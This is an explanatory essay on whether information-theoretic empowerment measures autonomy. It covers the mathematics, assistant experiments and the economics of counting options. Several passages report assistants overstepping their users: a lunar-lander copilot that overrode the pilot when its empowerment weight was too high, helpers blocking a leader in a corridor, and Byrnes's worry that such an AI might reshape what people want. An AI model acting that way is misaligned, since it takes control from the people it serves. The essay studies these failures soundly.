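# Whether information-theoretic empowerment measures what philosophers mean by autonomy

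## What empowerment and autonomy mean

Empowerment, in its technical sense, is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much a person's possible actions can influence the later state of the world. Computer scientists introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for robots and simulated animals, and some researchers now propose that an AI assistant should act to increase the empowerment of the person it helps. Autonomy is a much older idea from moral and political philosophy. It means self-governance, or directing one's life by motives, values and plans that are one's own.

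Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) connect empowerment to autonomy in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"). They trained simulated assistants on a reward that included an estimate of the human's empowerment, and they wrote that this objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state". Their assistants were goal-agnostic, meaning that they neither knew nor inferred what the person wanted. The more common approach is to guess the person's goal from her behavior and help with that, but a wrong guess can put her actual goal out of reach. Du and colleagues give the example of someone in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her down the hallway, or it could clear a path so that she can walk.

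If empowerment measures autonomy, a machine could protect people's self-governance without a theory of what they value. It is unclear whether it does when a person has options she does not want, has already made her choice, or has been manipulated into wanting something.

### From actions to bits

A state describes the world at one moment, in as much or as little detail as the modeller chooses. An action is anything the person can do in that state. Each action leads to a new state, either with certainty or with some probability.

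Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out a variable's value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it,

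I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the person's action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known. If the action determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information equals H(S′). If the action has no effect on the outcome, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Channel capacity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A sender puts signals into a channel, noise may garble them, and a receiver reads what comes out. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal. The capacity is the most that can get through under any choice of those frequencies.

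In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this to behavior. Actions play the part of the signal, the world is the channel, and the later state is what arrives. The empowerment of a person in state s is then the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s).

The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions available in s. Empowerment can also be calculated over a horizon of more than one step. With a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state after the last one.

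Empowerment takes a maximum over how often the person might pick each action, because assuming that they pick every action equally often can understate how much choice they have. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else, so the agent has two real choices. Equal frequencies would give about 0.08 of a bit, because the agent would pick the odd action only 1% of the time. The maximum, reached when the agent picks that action half the time, is 1 bit, which is the right figure for a choice between two things.

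Klyubin and colleagues measured influence at the agent's own sensor, so changes the agent could not perceive did not count. Most work on assistants uses the state of the world instead of the sensor reading. Either way, someone has to choose what the description includes, and that choice affects the score. In one of the original experiments, an agent moves about a grid containing a box it can push. When the sensor registers the box, the agent's five-step empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits near it. When the sensor leaves the box out, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

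### A hall with three doors

Without noise the formula reduces to counting. Each action then has exactly one result, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximize. Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and one can always arrange that by picking one action for each reachable state and giving those actions equal probability. For N distinct reachable states the result is

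E(s) = log₂ N.

Salge, Glackin and Polani give this derivation in *Empowerment* (2013). On an open grid, an agent that can stand still or move to any of four neighboring cells can be in 5 different cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Log₂ 61 is 5.93 bits, the value in the box experiment. Only distinct states count, which Du and colleagues illustrate with a robot that controls several doors. Opening a door adds nothing to the person's score if it leads to the same place as another door or is too small for her to pass through.

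Suppose a woman stands in a hall with three doors. She can stay where she is or go through any of them. One door leads to a library and another to a kitchen, and she can return to the hall from either room. The third door leads to the room where she wants to live, and it closes behind her for good. The state is only the place she is in, and doesn't include what she does inside a room or how she feels about it.

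| Where she stands | Reachable in one step | Score at horizon 1 | Reachable in two steps | Score at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | all four places | 2 bits | all four places | 2 bits |
| Library | library, hall | 1 bit | all four places | 2 bits |
| Kitchen | kitchen, hall | 1 bit | all four places | 2 bits |
| Third room | third room | 0 bits | third room | 0 bits |

The scores depend a good deal on the horizon. One step ahead, the library scores half as high as the hall. Two steps ahead, they tie, because she can walk back and choose again. The third room scores lower than both at every horizon.

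The third room still scores zero under a formula common in recent work, which scores the whole path and not just the place where it ends. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of it. Over two steps, nine different paths start from the hall (3.17 bits), six from the library (2.58 bits) and only one from the third room (0 bits).

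If the list of states also included whether she is cooking, reading or asleep, the third room would score above zero. But that would be a different model, and the added states would raise the other rooms' scores too.

Noise can lower the score even when every place remains within reach. If the kitchen door sticks, so that half the time she pushes it and stays in the hall, the hall's score falls from 2 bits to about 1.70. She can still reach all four places, but the outcome no longer always reveals the action. Someone who finds her in the hall cannot tell whether she chose to stay or tried the kitchen and failed. Since 1.70 is approximately the base-2 logarithm of 3.25, the kitchen now counts as only a quarter of a place.

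*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the measure as combining the variety of achievable outcomes with their controllability. If every action in the hall, including staying, sent her to one of the four places at random, H(S′) would still be 2 bits, but H(S′ | A) would also be 2 bits, so her empowerment would be zero despite the variety of outcomes.

The sticking door also shows why the measure appeals to people who build assistants. By planing the door, a helper can raise her score from 1.70 to 2 bits without knowing whether she likes to cook.

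### What she could do and what she does

Empowerment depends on a state, the actions available there and how the world responds, not on the person's behavior, as Belikov (2026) stresses in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. The distribution p(a) in the formula is used to find the capacity, and nobody has to act on it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the measure as concerned with the futures open to an agent from its present state, whatever its history. So the hall scores 2 bits whether the woman is eager to leave it, has never thought about leaving, or arrived a minute ago under guard.

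Effective empowerment is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name. It is the information that a person's actions do carry about later states, given how she and the assistant actually behave. Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), define it for a human and a robot who each follow a policy, that is, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At every step t they take the mutual information between the human's current action and a state at some randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. They then add these amounts up over time:

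effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ).

Aₜ is the human's action at step t, S⁺ is the later state, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula contains no maximum, partly because training provides samples only of what people do, not of what they might do under a better policy. Myers and colleagues also see an advantage in this, because an assistant that works from actual behavior should help people toward the states they want to reach rather than toward all states equally.

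In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, their name for the maximum, from effective empowerment. In their example, a hiker who stays at a mountain's peak, with every trail still open, keeps potential empowerment high, while a hiker who sometimes takes one trail and sometimes another has high effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and note that researchers sometimes confuse the two. For the same actions, outcomes and horizon, effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment.

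Effective empowerment can fall far below the maximum. For the woman in the hall, looking one step ahead with every door working, the maximum is 2 bits. If she goes through the third door seven times in ten and does each of the other three things one time in ten, her actions carry about 1.36 bits. To reach 2 bits, she would have to choose among all four at random, with equal probability. If she is certain of what she wants and always takes the third door, her effective empowerment is zero, because an observer learns nothing new from seeing what she did. An assistant that learned from many residents with different favorite rooms would record a higher figure even if no single resident's behavior varied, because the figure would describe their pooled behavior. Replacing the maximum with actual behavior brings a person's habits into the measure, but the measure still has no term for whether those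 habits express what she cares about.

### Self-governance and its neighbors

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentically the person's own, though some accounts of "positive" freedom come close to erasing this difference. Power is the capacity to bring things about, and someone can have plenty of it while acting on desires that a manipulator has planted. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and people can govern themselves badly and harm their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) also warns that self-government guarantees neither a wider range of future options nor the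 opportunities a person most wants. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive one's own, and the proposed criteria include endorsement on reflection, responsiveness to reasons and how the motive came about.

Given these distinctions, empowerment seems to measure power, or the part of freedom that consists in being able to act. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), call it a "goal-agnostic measure of capability", which seems about right. Du and colleagues used "autonomy" in a similar sense. Under that heading, their survey of human users asked whether people had enough control over a simulated lunar lander and whether the software copilot overrode them. They acknowledged different types of autonomy, including personal and moral, and suggested that philosophers and social scientists examine how empowering assistants affect each. The claim that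 an assistant "preserves the person's autonomy" is modest and testable if it means control over a lander, but if it means self-governance, it needs an argument that the formula does not provide.

The word "empowerment" can cause the same confusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, uses "disempowerment" in a quite different sense, in which a person is disempowered to the extent that her actions, or the actions others take on her behalf, are out of line with her values. When the woman walks through the third door, she loses all her empowerment in the information-theoretic sense, but by this definition the move doesn't disempower her if she values living in that room.

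### Three senses of "measures"

The claim that empowerment measures autonomy could mean that the two are identical, that empowerment is necessary for autonomy, or that it is a proxy for autonomy.

If empowerment were identical to autonomy, every additional bit of empowerment would be additional self-governance. The woman would lose all her autonomy when she entered the room she chose. If a builder added twelve rooms to the hall, giving her sixteen possible outcomes and 4 bits of empowerment, she would become twice as autonomous without changing her mind about anything. Few people would defend this view once it was spelled out. Du and colleagues did not build it into their assistants, whose reward was a sum of ordinary task terms and a weighted empowerment term. Still, an assistant trained on empowerment alone would behave as though empowerment and autonomy were identical.

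Empowerment is far more plausible as a necessary condition for autonomy. A person whose actions affect nothing cannot direct her life, however authentic her motives. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, and we might be able to state part of that requirement in bits. We would then need to decide when the condition applies. The woman has 2 bits when she chooses and none afterwards, so she passes if it applies at the moment of choice and fails if it applies throughout her life. We would also need to decide how high the score must be, because a necessary condition gives an assistant a reason to keep the score from dropping too low but no reason to maximize it.

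A proxy usually rises and falls with the thing one cares about and is easier to calculate. In 2013, Salge and colleagues presented empowerment as a proxy for an organism's preparedness, and through that for its evolutionary fitness, rather than for autonomy. The nearest thing to a numerical test of whether empowerment tracks autonomy compares it with people's ability to attain their goals, which is not self-governance but is arguably closer to it. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the two measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

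Proxies tend to fail when optimized hard. Du and colleagues found this in their lunar lander experiment, where the copilot's reward included a simplified stand-in for empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random trial runs. With a small weight on that term, the copilot steadied the craft and people landed it more often. With too large a weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

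## The case that raising empowerment protects autonomy

The case for assistants that empower people starts from how hard it is to know what someone wants. Myers and colleagues point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people act clumsily, may not know their own goals, and change their minds. An assistant that pursues a slightly wrong version of a person's goal can do serious damage. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites arguments that goals are also non-identifiable, meaning several different goals can fit the same behavior equally well. If so, watching someone for longer wouldn't always reveal their goal.

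Control over one's surroundings is useful for almost any goal. Someone who can open every door in a building can reach the library or the kitchen, whichever she wants. AI researchers call this general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom to act. So an assistant could help her by increasing her control and leaving the choice of goal to her. For example, it would clear a path through the blocked hallway that Du and colleagues describe and let her do the walking.

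Clearing the path is preferable for two separate reasons: it is safer when the assistant is likely to guess her goal wrong, and it keeps her as the one who acts. The first reason has little to do with autonomy in particular and would fade if machines became very good at reading people's goals, but the second would remain. Du and colleagues raise the second as its own question, because even an assistant that knows her goal has to decide how much to do in her place. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome.

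Empowerment captures only part of the difference between clearing her path and carrying her. The score depends on whether her actions determine where she ends up, not on whether she walks there herself. A robot that carried her wherever she pointed would give her the same score as a cleared hallway, as long as she could reach the same places in the same time. A robot that picked a destination itself and carried her there whatever she did would reduce her score to zero, even if it picked the right place. So the measure rewards an assistant for letting her decide, which arguably matters more for autonomy than who does the work.

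### Influence and access

Empowerment also has an advantage over simpler measures based only on which states remain reachable. As Yang and colleagues point out, a state can remain reachable while other agents or outside forces determine whether anyone gets there.

Suppose the woman in the hall with three doors has an assistant that carries out her choice half the time and otherwise puts her in one of the four places at random. She can still reach every place, so counting reachable places still gives 2 bits, but her empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment, which is also about 0.45 bits here if she tries all four options equally often.

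The difference between having access to an outcome and controlling it matters for autonomy. A prisoner whose guard sometimes takes her to the library has access to it, but she doesn't decide when she goes. A list of the places she can reach would include the library, just as it would for someone with a key. An assistant that gradually took over a person's decisions, while leaving every outcome possible, would lower that person's empowerment without changing the list of outcomes they could reach.

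In a study of bystanders, Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant can reduce bystanders' influence while it empowers its own user. An empowerment score for one person does not measure that loss.

### An alternative to Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots that live and work among people. Isaac Asimov's three laws require the robots in his science fiction to avoid injuring humans or letting them come to harm, to obey human orders, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani share these aims but doubt that a robot could follow rules that depend on a word like "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court.

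Salge and Polani replace Asimov's three laws of robotics with three channel capacities that the robot maintains. The person's empowerment, measured from her actions to what she later perceives, replaces the law against harm. Transfer empowerment, measured from her actions to what the robot perceives, replaces the law of obedience. It is high when the robot stays where she can affect it and responds to her predictably. The robot's own empowerment replaces the law of self-protection.

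A robot of this kind can protect people without a concept of injury. A dead person can't affect anything, so her empowerment is zero, and an injury that limits what she can do lowers it. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to her, because the robot is in her way. When she is too far from the beam to pass it within the horizon, blocking it doesn't raise her empowerment.

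So the same quantity gives the robot reason both to step in and to keep out of the way. A rule against harm gives it only a reason to step in, and a robot that followed only that rule might keep her indoors. Salge and Polani also cite a study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. This is some evidence that empowerment corresponds to something people care about, though feeling in control of a task is very different from governing one's life.

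Salge and Polani thought human empowerment best suited to keeping a robot from obstructing people in the short term, and they did not offer it as a complete account of ethical behavior. Their proposal requires the robot to recognize the person, model what she can do and perceive, and look far enough ahead. Environmental laws, for example, restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would count the restriction without the later benefit.

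### What people want in the long run

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, went much further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), arguing that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

Humans reproduce decades after they are born, and Cannell argues that no brain could plan every action around an event so far away. Evolution instead gave people drives that build up their ability to act, such as curiosity and the desire for status. On this view, much of the apparent complexity of human values comes from empowerment, with sexual attraction and love of family as the main exceptions. Cannell thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change if people come to live for thousands of years. An AI that fixed today's version of those values in place could do great harm, whereas options would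 stay useful whatever people came to want.

Cannell also responds to the worry that proxies fail under heavy optimization. The further ahead one plans, the more similar the best plans for different goals become, because nearly all of them begin by gathering knowledge, wealth and influence. Empowerment estimates the value of that shared beginning. If Cannell is right, optimizing heavily for empowerment does little damage as long as the planning horizon is long.

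As early evidence, Cannell cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained an assistant to increase the number of states another agent could reach. In a simple grid world, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and, given a long enough horizon, moved out of its way. In a game of tag, assistants with this kind of objective protected their partner better than assistants trained directly on the task.

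I think the weak point is the step from shared means to shared ends, but we can state the difficulty without a theory of ends.

Two people may both save money for twenty years and then spend it on different things. An assistant can serve both by making them richer while they save, but once they start to spend, it has to know what each wants. In reply to comments, Cannell conceded that people would give up some short-term benefit. He suggested that an AI could use learned human values for the short term, which brings back the goal inference that the proposal was meant to avoid.

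Cannell's argument is also more about people's long-run interests than their self-governance. It supports autonomy only if the values people end up with are still their own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that an AI with this aim might change what people want.

### A person boxed in

Du and colleagues tested the worry about wrong guesses. They simulated a person on a grid who heads straight for a goal space but can't move the blocks around her. An assistant can push any block into a neighboring open space. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. Four blocks surround the person at the center of the grid in one set-up, and two blocks trap her in a corner in the other.

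The empowering assistant estimated the human's options by simulating 1,000 possible sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. The goal-inferring assistant updated the probability of each candidate goal after every move she made. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

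| Assistant | Center: success | Center: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

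The step counts leave out failed trials. Inference always worked when its list of goals was short and correct, and from the center it was nearly twice as fast as empowerment. When the list was long or mistaken, inference failed about half the time from the center.

The failures all had a similar cause. The assistant moved a block onto the true goal, and the person walked up to the block and waited. Because she had stopped moving, the assistant got no new evidence, and both stayed there until time ran out. An empowering assistant would have moved the block, because it left her one fewer place to go.

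This is good evidence that a wrong guess can keep someone from reaching her goal, but weaker evidence against goal inference in general. A better design could treat a person standing still beside a block as a sign that something has gone wrong. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment at that point, and they accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer goals accurately.

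The test also suits empowerment well because the person always starts out trapped and her goal is always a space on the grid, so almost any new freedom brings her closer to being able to reach it. Du and colleagues chose these situations because a trapped person needs help most. These situations show less about someone who already has plenty of options.

### Learning influence from behavior

Simulating possible futures works on a small grid and becomes difficult in a larger world. When Myers and colleagues repeated the grid test with more blocks, up to ten, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They proposed to estimate effective empowerment from experience instead, by asking how much more likely the person's action made whatever happened later:

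log [ P(later state | current state, both agents' actions) / P(later state | current state, assistant's action) ].

The average of this quantity is the mutual information between her action and the later state. If knowing her action makes the later state twice as likely, the quantity is 1 bit. Nobody knows these probabilities in a complicated environment, so the method learns their ratio as follows.

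1. The assistant and a simulated human act together, and the program records their actions and the states that followed.
2. One neural network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers. A second network does the same without the human's action, and a third does it for a later state.
3. Contrastive training teaches the networks to tell real pairs from false ones. A moment and the state that followed it should get a high matching score, and a moment paired with a state from some other time should get a low one. After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the state is after that moment than in general.
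4. The program subtracts the score that leaves out the human's action from the score that includes it. The difference estimates the log ratio above, up to a constant, and serves as the assistant's reward.

The assistant then learns by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. A version that maximized only the immediate reward did much worse.

Myers and colleagues tried the method in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play took the human's role. The table shows the average game reward in three kitchens.

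| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment ranked first in every kitchen. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was almost full. The assistant followed the human's lead, as we would expect if raising empowerment protects autonomy, since filling the other pot would have made the human's choice matter less.

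The comparison with reward inference is less impressive because the baseline was weak. In two of the three kitchens, reward inference did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues note that they did not test the assistant with real people and that it needs to observe the human's actions, which may be hard outside a game.

### Leaving decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried the idea with real users in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, using an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. These assistants often produce a large block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that routine code is easy to predict, so typing it gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out. If the assistant writes the routine part and stops where the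 text becomes hard to predict, the programmer gets to make the next real decision.

The training needs no ratings from users. It cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was about 80% in the simulations and about 6% (one in sixteen) in the study with real people.

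In that study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. They didn't know which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (word fragments).

| Result | Empowerment | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
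| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. People preferred the empowering assistant even though it did less for them. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Given the acceptance rates, each person accepted on average roughly 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 from the other.

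That result fits the idea that a good assistant should leave decisions to the user, but it could also mean that people dislike interruptions. Simulations with a language model replacing the programmer give some evidence that brevity isn't the whole explanation. Limiting an untrained assistant to ten tokens produced similar acceptance rates with two of the three models tested, but fewer correct programs.

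The training rule that Ellis and colleagues use is only loosely tied to influence. It is based on how unpredictable the next piece of text is, which is an upper limit on effective empowerment and can be much larger. A programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to predict yet have almost no effect on the program. And if nearly every programmer handles some case the same way, the assistant will treat it as routine, even for a programmer who would have stopped to think about it. She can still reject the suggestion, but the assistant will not have shown her that there was a decision to make.

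### What the mathematics guarantees

Experiments cover only the situations that someone has set up. Myers and colleagues also proved a general result that links effective empowerment to how well people achieve their goals:

E^(1/2) ≤ (β/e) J.

E is effective empowerment, and e is the constant 2.718. J is the human's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all the reward functions she might have. A reward function represents what she wants by assigning a value to each state. β measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. The result holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1, which means the assistant looks far ahead.

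The proof has two main steps. In the long run, her present actions carry information about the future only through what they reveal about her goal, which determines her later behavior. So E can't exceed the information her actions carry about her goal. But her actions reveal her goal only to the extent that she stands to gain by choosing one over another. If all her actions were worth the same to her, she would pick among them at random and reveal nothing. This limits the information to (βJ/e)², and taking square roots gives the theorem.

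Rearranging the theorem shows that J is at least (e/β)√E. If β is 10 and E is 1, measured with natural logarithms, her average reward is at least 0.27. Raising E raises this minimum but not necessarily the reward itself, which may already be well above the minimum and could even fall.

The more serious limit comes from averaging over goals. Myers and colleagues assume that the possible reward functions are spread uniformly, so no state is more likely to matter to the woman than any other. Suppose an assistant raises her chances of reaching the library and the kitchen from 50% to 90% each, but lowers her chance of reaching the third room from 50% to 10%. If all three rooms are equally likely goals, her average chance of success rises from 50% to about 63%. But she wants to live in the third room, which she is now less likely to reach.

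So the theorem bounds reward averaged over the goals a person might have, and it gives no guarantee about the goal she does have. The average may be what matters to a designer who serves many people with evenly spread goals, but it is a poor substitute for that guarantee when the concern is one person's autonomy. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can be extended to uneven goals with a correction that favors the more likely states, but an assistant would then need to know which states are more likely.

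The theorem also assumes that, with unlimited time, the human can reach every state. The hall does not meet this assumption, because nobody who enters the third room can get back to the library.

A later result also depends on evenly spread goals. In October 2026 Ji and colleagues, including Myers, proved that when the number of states is finite and the possible rewards favor no direction over any other, a state's potential empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it did not know in advance. When the possible rewards are uneven, a state with high empowerment may give no such benefit. In environments with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit shrinks toward zero.

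People's goals are uneven. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe, we care whether a room is clean and not where each speck of dust lies. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant chooses what her controls will do. It can connect them to seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Or the assistant can disconnect the switches and let her attain whichever of the four goals she has. She can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories. Her empowerment is then only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would give her the switches.

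In the measure's favor, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that a person needs at least log₂ N bits of empowerment to be able to attain with certainty whichever of N mutually exclusive goals she chooses. If there are four such goals, a score below 2 bits means there is at least one she cannot attain with certainty. A score of 9 bits, however, does not guarantee that she can attain any of them.

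## Whether freedom can be measured by counting options

Economists were trying to value people's options without knowing what they want long before anyone trained an AI assistant to do it. They call the set of options open to a person a menu, and their standard method values a menu by its best item, since that is the one the person will choose. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favorite occupation is civil engineering. Suppose that on one menu civil engineering is the only job open to her, and on another she can choose it from a broad array of good jobs. The standard method ranks the two menus equally because they have the same best item, yet Jill seems freer with the second.

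If she is freer, something besides the best item has to matter, and the simplest candidate is the number of items.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived counting from three axioms about when one menu offers more freedom than another:

- Indifference between single-option menus: every menu with exactly one option offers the same freedom, whatever the option is.
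- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: if the same new option joins two menus that both lacked it, their ranking stays as it was.

Pattanaik and Xu's three conditions each look reasonable alone. A person with only one option has no choice to make, so all one-option menus offer equal freedom. A second option gives her a choice, so it adds freedom. Adding the same new option to two menus shouldn't change which offers more freedom. But the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions orders menus by their number of options, with menus of the same size tied. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this the "naive principle of simply counting".

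The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so if one menu ties with a second and the second ties with a third, the first ties with the third. Tea alone ties with coffee alone by indifference. Adding milk to both preserves the tie by independence, so {tea, milk} ties with {coffee, milk}. By the same reasoning, {coffee, milk} ties with {coffee, juice}. Then {tea, milk} ties with {coffee, juice} by transitivity, even though the two menus share no items. Swapping one item at a time in this way shows that any two menus of equal size tie.

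For menus of unequal size, the argument starts from strict monotonicity, which ranks {tea, milk} above {tea}. Adding coffee to both menus preserves the ranking, so {tea, milk, coffee} ranks above {tea, coffee}. Repeating this step shows that every menu ranks above any menu made by removing one of its items. To compare a long menu with a short one, items are removed from the long menu until both are the same size. The trimmed menu ranks equally with the short one, so the full menu ranks above the short one.

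### The same ranking in bits

Without noise, a person's empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of states she can reach. If each reachable state is an option, empowerment ranks menus by their number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem requires, because log₂ N rises with N. It also satisfies each of the theorem's axioms. A single reachable state gives 0 bits, whether it is a room the person wants to be in or a prison cell. A second state raises the score to 1 bit, and adding one more state to each of two menus doesn't change which ranks higher.

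The number of options and its logarithm, measured in bits, can still rank gambles differently. Suppose an assistant can leave someone with five options for certain, or take an even chance of leaving her with one or with sixteen. The gamble has a higher average count, 8.5 against 5, but a lower average in bits, 2 against 2.32, so an assistant that maximized average bits would choose the certain five. Using the logarithm gives the assistant more reason to help people with few options than people with many, which seems right, though the axioms don't require it.

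Noise also makes empowerment differ from a count of options, as in the example of the sticking kitchen door. Pattanaik and Xu's options are things the person is certain to get if she picks them. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys several problems that involve ranking sets, including choice under complete uncertainty, where the set contains outcomes that might occur rather than options to pick from. The count is the same whether the set contains options or possible outcomes, but empowerment differs. The objections that follow arise even when every option is certain.

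The assistant objective closest to the economists' count comes from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), which trains a helper to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader, and defines choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader has some chance of being in after n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves, and cannot exceed the logarithm of discrete choice. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. In a world without noise, entropic choice is a form of effective empowerment. In practice, a helper can estimate entropic choice by watching the leader, without needing a simulator.

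Franzmeyer and colleagues then checked whether more choice went with more success. In a foraging game, a leader and its partner had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum and its reward was 94.3% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much reward as one trained on the leader's own reward. So the number of open options can be a good guide to the leader's success when its main problem is having too few.

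In one of their grid worlds, the helper sometimes hindered the leader. The leader could reach its target, at the end of a corridor, without help. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave the future a lot of weight, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end has few exits and so offers little choice. It kept clear only with a longer horizon, which is the result Cannell cited. In the same corridor, Du and colleagues' empowerment method left the leader alone at a horizon of one step but blocked the way at three and twelve. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the stand-in for the leader's empowerment also included the helper's own empowerment.

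### Three bad options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected counting options as a measure of freedom soon after Pattanaik and Xu proposed it. A woman choosing among three options she finds terrible seems less free than she would be with three she finds excellent. A count ranks the two menus equal, and so does empowerment, at 1.58 bits each. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the objection with two one-item menus, a rotten apple and a good apple, which a count also ranks equal.

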